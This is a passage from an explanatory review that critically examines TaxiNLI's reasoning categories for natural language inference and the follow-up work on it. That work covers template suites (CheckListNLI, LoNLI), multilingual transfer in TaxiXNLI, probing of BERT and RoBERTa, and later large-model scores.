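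This shortage also limits the Bayesian network. Fifteen yes-or-no categories have 32,768 possible combinations, more than four times the number of development pairs, so a network that estimated accuracy separately for each combination would have no data for most of them. The team also tried to learn a network's structure from the data, and attributed the unintuitive results to the limited number of observations.

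Noise from small numbers could easily produce a sizeable drop in accuracy on taxonomic pairs, but it is an unlikely explanation for one on causal pairs. K and colleagues' counts imply 2,353 causal pairs in the full dataset. If about 1,800 of these are development pairs, the standard error at 80% accuracy is only about one percentage point.

Errors in the category labels are a separate source of uncertainty that a larger sample wouldn't remove. Since the annotators often disagreed, some pairs labelled causal probably belong in other categories, and some pairs without that label probably need causal reasoning. Random errors tend to make the categories look more alike than they are, while systematic errors could bias the comparison in either direction.

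### Does familiar data rule out other explanations?

Joshi and colleagues argue that low accuracy in a TaxiNLI category can't be blamed on a "lack of data" or an "unnatural distribution", because the pairs come from an existing dataset to which the models had already been exposed. Either explanation could apply when a model fails on specially written test sentences, which may be unnatural or unlike any the model had a chance to learn from.

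The argument is fairly strong against the charge that the examples are unnatural. The models hadn't trained on the development pairs, but crowdworkers wrote those pairs under the same instructions as the training pairs. Half of MNLI's development data comes from genres outside the training set, but BERT did equally well on both halves, and RoBERTa lost only 2.3 points on the unfamiliar genres.

A lack of training data may explain the errors in some categories but not in others. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs. If categories are as common there as in TaxiNLI, the models trained on about 92,000 causal pairs but only about 740 taxonomic ones. A shortage of examples is therefore unlikely to explain BERT's trouble with causal pairs, but it could plausibly explain errors on taxonomic pairs, and perhaps on spatial and relational ones.

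The argument leaves out that the development pairs have the same artifacts as the training pairs, so any shortcut that worked in training will also work on the test. High scores are therefore weaker evidence of reasoning ability, while low scores are stronger evidence of difficulty, because the models failed even with the shortcuts available. Results can differ on unfamiliar sentences. On the template tests in *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT*, BERT scored higher on causal reasoning (70%) than on spatial reasoning (53%).

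### Do the models represent the categories internally?

Joshi and colleagues also tested whether BERT and RoBERTa internally separate kinds of reasoning without having been trained on the category labels. These models process text in layers, and each layer represents every word or word fragment as a list of numbers. For each pair and layer, the team took the highest value at each position across these lists, then attached the list for a special marker that the models use for classification.

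To make the result visible, they used t-SNE, a method that places each pair as a point on a flat plot and tries to keep pairs with similar numbers close together. They coloured the points by category. In BERT, lexical pairs separate from the others as early as layer 3 of 12, and pairs with logical connectives separate at layer 6. Deductions and syntactic pairs form groups only in the late layers. (The first version of the paper had lexical pairs separating at layer 2, and deductions and syntactic pairs at layer 6, so either the plots or the team's reading of them changed before publication.)

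Joshi and colleagues infer that the models implicitly capture information about the categories. They suggest that future systems could detect what kind of reasoning a pair needs and give it special treatment.

Simpler features of the text could explain the groups. In a lexical pair the two texts are nearly identical, so an early layer might separate these pairs by the number of shared words. Pairs with connectives often contain words such as "not" or "if", which could also set them apart. Length could matter too, because the highest value among many words tends to be greater than the highest among a few.

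In the late layers, the groups also correlate with the gold labels. Nearly all the syntactic pairs lie in the region of the plot occupied by entailments. Fine-tuning trains a model to separate entailments from contradictions and neutral pairs, so a category made up mostly of entailments would form a group even if the model did not represent syntactic reasoning at all. A better test would be to plot only the entailments and see whether the syntactic ones still form a separate group.

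The same confound could also explain the strong correlation the team reports in the first version between how clearly a category forms a group and how well the models do on it. A category with one dominant gold label would tend to form a tight group in the late layers, and the models would do well on it if that label were easy to predict.

A model may represent a category without using it to answer. Ravichander and colleagues showed this with verb tense. They trained older NLI models on MNLI pairs in which the main verbs of both texts were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. They then trained a second classifier to identify a sentence's tense from the model's internal representation of it. Guessing would have scored 50%, but for one model this classifier scored 82.8%, almost the same as the 82.9% it scored when the model had trained on the same number of ordinary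 MNLI pairs.

Much of the information about tense came from earlier training on ordinary text. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced that model's pretrained word representations with random ones and trained it on MNLI, the second classifier's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. They did not test BERT or RoBERTa, but those models have much more pretraining, which could produce groups unrelated to NLI. Plotting the same pairs before fine-tuning would help to check this. Ravichander and colleagues point to a more direct test of whether a model uses a category, which is to alter its internal representations and see whether its answers change.

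## What happened when the taxonomy was used on new tests, languages and models?

Many TaxiNLI pairs mix several kinds of reasoning, so in 2021 Ishan Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury wrote new examples, each meant to test only one kind. They presented this test suite, CheckListNLI, in *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT*.

### Testing one capability at a time

CheckListNLI uses the CheckList method of Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a person writes a sentence template with blanks and software fills them from lists of words. In one negation template, the premise is "X, but not Y, is a PROFESSION" and the hypothesis is "Y is a PROFESSION". The correct answer is contradiction, whatever names and jobs fill the blanks. The suite has 194 templates and about 184,000 examples.

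Its 17 capabilities are TaxiNLI's 15 categories with a few changes. It restores numerical reasoning, with templates such as "Bill, Patrick, Thomas, Joseph and Scott are the only children of Mark" and "Mark has 5 children." It also adds a pragmatic group, made up of implicature and presupposition, and includes factivity under presupposition.

Two annotators assigned NLI labels to five random examples from each template, with high agreement (kappa = 0.81). They did not judge which capability each template tests, so those assignments depend on the team's judgment.

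The team tested models trained on MNLI but not on the templates. BERT fell from 84.5% on MNLI to 59.4% on CheckListNLI, and RoBERTa fell from 90.2% to 68.2%. DeBERTa-large, a newer model, scored only slightly higher than RoBERTa on CheckListNLI, at 69.9%. Giving all 17 capabilities equal weight would put BERT at about 59% and RoBERTa at about 71%, so the suite's mix of capabilities doesn't explain the drop.

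BERT's 59% result does not show that it has 59% of the reasoning ability that NLI needs, because its scores varied with the words used in a template. On the "but not" template with male names, BERT scored 0% when the profession was "engineer" and 92% when it was "professor". The logic is the same in both cases, so neither score measures how well BERT handles negation. Similarly, on a comparative template, BERT never inferred from "X is big. Y is bigger" that Y is bigger than X, but it always made the equivalent inference with "creepy".

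Other averages are misleading because the model gave mostly one answer. Given two people's birth years, such as 2004 for Grace and 1998 for Susan, RoBERTa accepted 95.6% of true hypotheses about who was born first but rejected none of the false ones. It was nearly always answering "entailment", so its average of about 48% doesn't show partial skill at comparing years. RoBERTa's skill at coreference, however, seems real. When a premise used "he" and "she" to give a man's and a woman's jobs, RoBERTa was right on 97.7% of the true hypotheses and 92.6% of the false ones. BERT was right on 99.5% of the true ones but only 4.7% of the false ones.

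A different problem with the implicature scores is that some templates appear twice with different correct answers. In one example, silverware and a plate lie on the table, Barbara asks for the plate, and the model must judge whether she also asked for the silverware. Logically this is unknown, so the boolean version of the template counts "neutral" as correct. A listener would normally assume she didn't, so the implicature version counts "contradiction" as correct. RoBERTa scored 99.8% on the boolean version and 0% on the implicature version, and no model could do well on both without being told which reading to use. RoBERTa's low score on implicature (35%) is therefore partly due to how the team built the test.

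The team also asked ten participants in the International Linguistics Olympiad to predict the models' answers after seeing answers to similar examples. On average, they predicted BERT's answers correctly on 61.4 of 125 examples, and did 12.5% better on RoBERTa. The team takes this as a sign that RoBERTa is more predictable. But RoBERTa is also right more often, so participants who gave the correct answer as their prediction would probably also have done better on RoBERTa.

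### Why the rankings changed

The table compares the conclusions that Joshi and colleagues drew from TaxiNLI with the models' accuracy on the templates.

| Category | Conclusion from TaxiNLI | BERT on templates | RoBERTa on templates | What the templates include |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | Harder | 70% | 93% | Paired verbs, such as "taught" and "learnt" |
| Coreference | Harder | 59% | 74% | Matching "he" and "she" to names |
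| Negation | Easier | 67% | 67% | "But not" in the premise |
| Spatial | Easier | 53% | 36% | Compass turns, distances, left and right |
| Syntactic | Easier | 96% | 100% | Omitted words, as in "and Steve is too" |

On the templates, causal reasoning is the third easiest of the 17 capabilities for RoBERTa, and negation is in the lower half. This only partly reverses TaxiNLI's results, because TaxiNLI's evidence was weak for spatial reasoning and, for causal reasoning, was significant only for BERT. BERT's template scores for causal reasoning and negation are almost the same.

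Still, the change for causal reasoning is large, and much of it is due to differences in what the tests contain. TaxiNLI's causal pairs often concern people's motives. In the causal templates, "Katherine taught science to Nancy" entails "Nancy learnt science from Katherine." That inference requires knowing only how the two verbs relate, and TaxiNLI's annotators might well have labelled it lexical or relational. The team found causal templates tricky to write because such reasoning often goes beyond the form of a sentence, and ended up with six templates.

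Negation scores changed in the opposite direction. The shortcut of answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a negative word doesn't help with "Janet, but not Stephen, is a dancer", where the "not" is in the premise and the model has to work out which person it applies to. All the models did badly on this template. Because there are only seven negation templates, failing one completely lowers the negation score by 14 points.

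The spatial templates require more reasoning than most MNLI pairs about places. In one MNLI pair that TaxiNLI labels spatial, the premise is that Edinburgh Zoo is just behind a hospital, and the hypothesis is that the two are far apart. In one template, by contrast, Michael faces east, turns round and now faces west. BERT and RoBERTa both scored 0% on this template. Other spatial templates require comparing two distances in miles, which is partly a numerical task.

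These results are a good reason not to treat a category as one ability. A model's score on causal reasoning describes only how it did on a particular set of causal examples. If those examples test whether it understands "lend" and "borrow", the score is little evidence that it can judge why people acted as they did.

### Training with one capability left out

The same three researchers expanded the suite to 363 templates and 363,000 examples in *LoNLI*, which took close to 40 hours of template writing. They argue that TaxiNLI does not control for annotation artifacts that its pairs may have inherited from MNLI, and that it is hard to extend because annotators need extensive training. Both criticisms seem fair. Templates let the team balance entailments and contradictions among examples containing words like "not", although the suite has relatively few neutral examples because these are hard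 to generate automatically.

The overall scores reported for LoNLI may be unreliable because they match CheckListNLI's to the decimal for all five models, even though the suite had nearly doubled in size. The team may have carried the old figures over.

In one experiment, the team trained RoBERTa on templates for 16 capabilities and tested it on the seventeenth. Accuracy was close to 99% on the capabilities it had been trained on, but on the missing one it averaged 70.5% if the model had first been trained on MNLI and 64.8% if it had not. When the missing capability was boolean, accuracy was 57%. RoBERTa's average on CheckListNLI without any template training was also about 70.5%, so training on the other capabilities seems to have helped very little.

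*LoNLI* concludes that most capabilities need some information that the others do not supply. A simpler possibility is that the model had learned the sentence patterns. RoBERTa reached nearly 100% after training on just 2% of the suite, and its test examples came from the same templates as its training examples. Leaving a capability out of training removes a set of patterns as well as a kind of reasoning. The team could separate the two by leaving out only some of each capability's templates. If accuracy on those templates fell just as far, the experiment would provide little evidence about reasoning.

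Another result supports this doubt. When the team trained a model on one capability and tested it on others, accuracy rose on average by about 10 points on spatial templates and about 13 on numerical ones, though the gains varied widely. The other templates contain hardly any information about space or numbers, and the team attributes the gains to unintended patterns.

Training on outside data didn't help much either. One dataset was the artificial corpus by Salvatore and colleagues from which TaxiNLI took its logical connectives. After further training on it, BERT gained 2 points on boolean templates, but RoBERTa lost nearly 10 points on them and 30 on temporal ones.

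### Reasoning types in nine other languages

K and colleagues used the taxonomy to study multilingual models. These models learn from text in many languages, so researchers can fine-tune them on English NLI and test them in, say, Hindi. The team used Bing to translate TaxiNLI into Spanish, French, Russian, Hindi, Arabic, Vietnamese, Chinese, Swahili and Urdu, and called the result TaxiXNLI. They merged some of the rarer categories, leaving nine, and kept the English labels.

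They then measured the transfer gap, which is a model's accuracy in English minus its accuracy in another language. They tested multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R, which was pretrained on much more text. The gaps below are averages over the nine languages, in percentage points.

| Category | mBERT | XLM-R | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 18.38 | 8.14 | 10.24 |
| Boolean | 19.68 | 11.29 | 8.39 |
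| Lexical | 20.52 | 12.37 | 8.15 |
| Factivity | 18.19 | 11.49 | 6.70 |
| Causal | 15.41 | 8.76 | 6.65 |
| Quantifier, conditional, comparative | 18.52 | 12.38 | 6.14 |
| Syntactic | 18.21 | 12.69 | 5.52 |
| Relational, spatial, temporal, coreference | 15.06 | 10.29 | 4.77 |
| World and taxonomic knowledge | 11.59 | 10.45 | 1.14 |

The gap for negation more than halved, while the gap for knowledge barely changed. K and colleagues attribute the improvements to the additional pretraining text, though the two models differ in other ways. Knowledge also started with the smallest gap, and only 301 test pairs require it, so its small improvement is uncertain. A small gap isn't always a good sign, because a model that already does badly on causal pairs in English has less accuracy to lose in Hindi.

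Negation transfers well, and K and colleagues suggest this is because most languages have a few standard negative words, which a model can learn to match with "not" and "never". The exception is Swahili, where negation transfers badly. Swahili often marks negation inside the verb, so "I am not singing" becomes the single word "siimbi". The team thinks XLM-R may have seen too little Swahili to connect such forms with separate words like "not".

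Bad translation could also have caused the Swahili result, since losing one "not" can reverse the correct answer. To reduce this problem, the team labelled about 1,400 pairs from XNLI, an existing multilingual dataset, for a few categories. Swahili was still the exception on those pairs, so machine translation can't be the whole explanation.

The team also gave the models a few extra training examples in the target language, all from one category. On the machine-translated test, this reduced errors on causal pairs in all the languages they compared, but much of the benefit disappeared on the XNLI pairs. The models might have learned quirks of the translations, though the XNLI set has only 61 causal pairs, too few for a firm conclusion.

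### Do the labels survive translation?

Keeping the English labels makes sense only if a translated pair needs the same reasoning as the original. To check this, K and colleagues had native speakers of Hindi, Spanish and Swahili relabel 200 translated pairs in each language. The speakers had first received training similar to that of the original annotators. The researchers compared the new labels with the English ones using F1, which is twice the number of shared labels divided by the total number of labels in the two sets, so a perfect match scores 1. The scores were 0.22 for Hindi, 0.25 for Spanish and 0.21 for Swahili.

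The simple accuracies look much better, at 81%, 69% and 84%, but they also count the boxes that both annotators left empty.

Poor translation was one cause of the mismatch. The Swahili annotator judged 36.8% of the pairs fully garbled and 39.8% partly garbled, compared with 8.9% and 18.4% for Hindi. Annotators were supposed to leave unrelated texts without category labels, and a garbled pair can look unrelated. Translation also changed some meanings slightly. In Swahili, for example, the claim that extremists should have gone further became a claim about distance.

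Labels also differed because annotators reasoned differently about the same texts. For the premise "I'm from New York" and the hypothesis "I'm from Texas," the English annotator chose world knowledge. The Swahili annotator had a perfect translation but reasoned that New York is far from Texas and chose the spatial label. Mistakes also contributed, and K and colleagues call one of the Swahili labels wrong and one of the English labels dubious.

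I suspect translation matters less here than it first appears. The two original annotators worked on the same English texts and still had an average intersection-over-union of only 0.241. If the team computed F1 over all the labels together, scores of 0.21 to 0.25 correspond to an intersection-over-union of roughly 0.12 to 0.14. Translation may have made agreement worse, but agreement was already poor in English. K and colleagues conclude that translation does not change which logical and knowledge categories a pair needs. The category definitions make that plausible, but labels this inconsistent can't confirm it.

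### Use by other researchers and on newer models

Aditya and Choudhury are co-authors of all three follow-ups, and most of the work that builds on TaxiNLI's categories seems to come from its creators. Among other researchers, Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *GLoRE*, included all 10,071 pairs in a collection of 12 logical reasoning datasets, but ignored the category labels and reported only overall accuracy. They also describe the categories as including mathematical reasoning, which Joshi and colleagues had dropped before labelling. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark for comparing human and AI reasoning, describes TaxiNLI similarly.

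In a later version of their paper, Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 60.1% on TaxiNLI without any training on the task, and QwQ-32B, an open model from 2025 that reasons at length before answering, scored 82.0%. They give the human average as 97%.

BERT scored about 85% on MNLI in 2020 after training on hundreds of thousands of MNLI pairs, which taught it where crowdworkers draw the line between "neutral" and the other answers. GPT-4 had to guess where that line was, so its lower score doesn't show that it reasons worse than BERT. The set-up may matter too, because Liu and colleagues' own fine-tuned RoBERTa-base scored only 49.9%. The human figure is also hard to reconcile with the 86.7% of answers on which TaxiNLI's annotators matched the gold label. If 86.7% is closer to the truth, QwQ-32B was already near human performance.

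Without scores by category, these results don't show whether causal pairs are still harder than the rest. Tests that use other lists of reasoning types give some indirect evidence. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini on 6,235 questions. The best reached about 80% overall, and different models led on different tasks and types of reasoning. Syllogisms and questions about artificial languages remained hard. The scores are out of date because the best models are now much better, but they suggest that models newer than BERT still handled some types of reasoning better than others.

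Newer models may also make labelling cheaper, though the early results were modest. For *LiTEx*, researchers gave GPT-4o two examples of each of the scheme's eight categories and asked it to sort people's written explanations into them. It matched the human annotator 58.3% of the time, while a BERT model fine-tuned on half of the data reached 70.2%.

Aditya has continued to test models by making controlled changes to their tasks. *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency through Ontology-guided Interventions* (2025), co-written by Aditya, uses a structured list of ways to alter mathematics and coding problems. All the models tested did significantly worse on the altered versions. *PragWorld* (2025), from Aditya's group, makes small changes to conversations and asks yes-or-no questions about them. The models struggled to stay accurate, partly because they lost track of the people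 and things under discussion.
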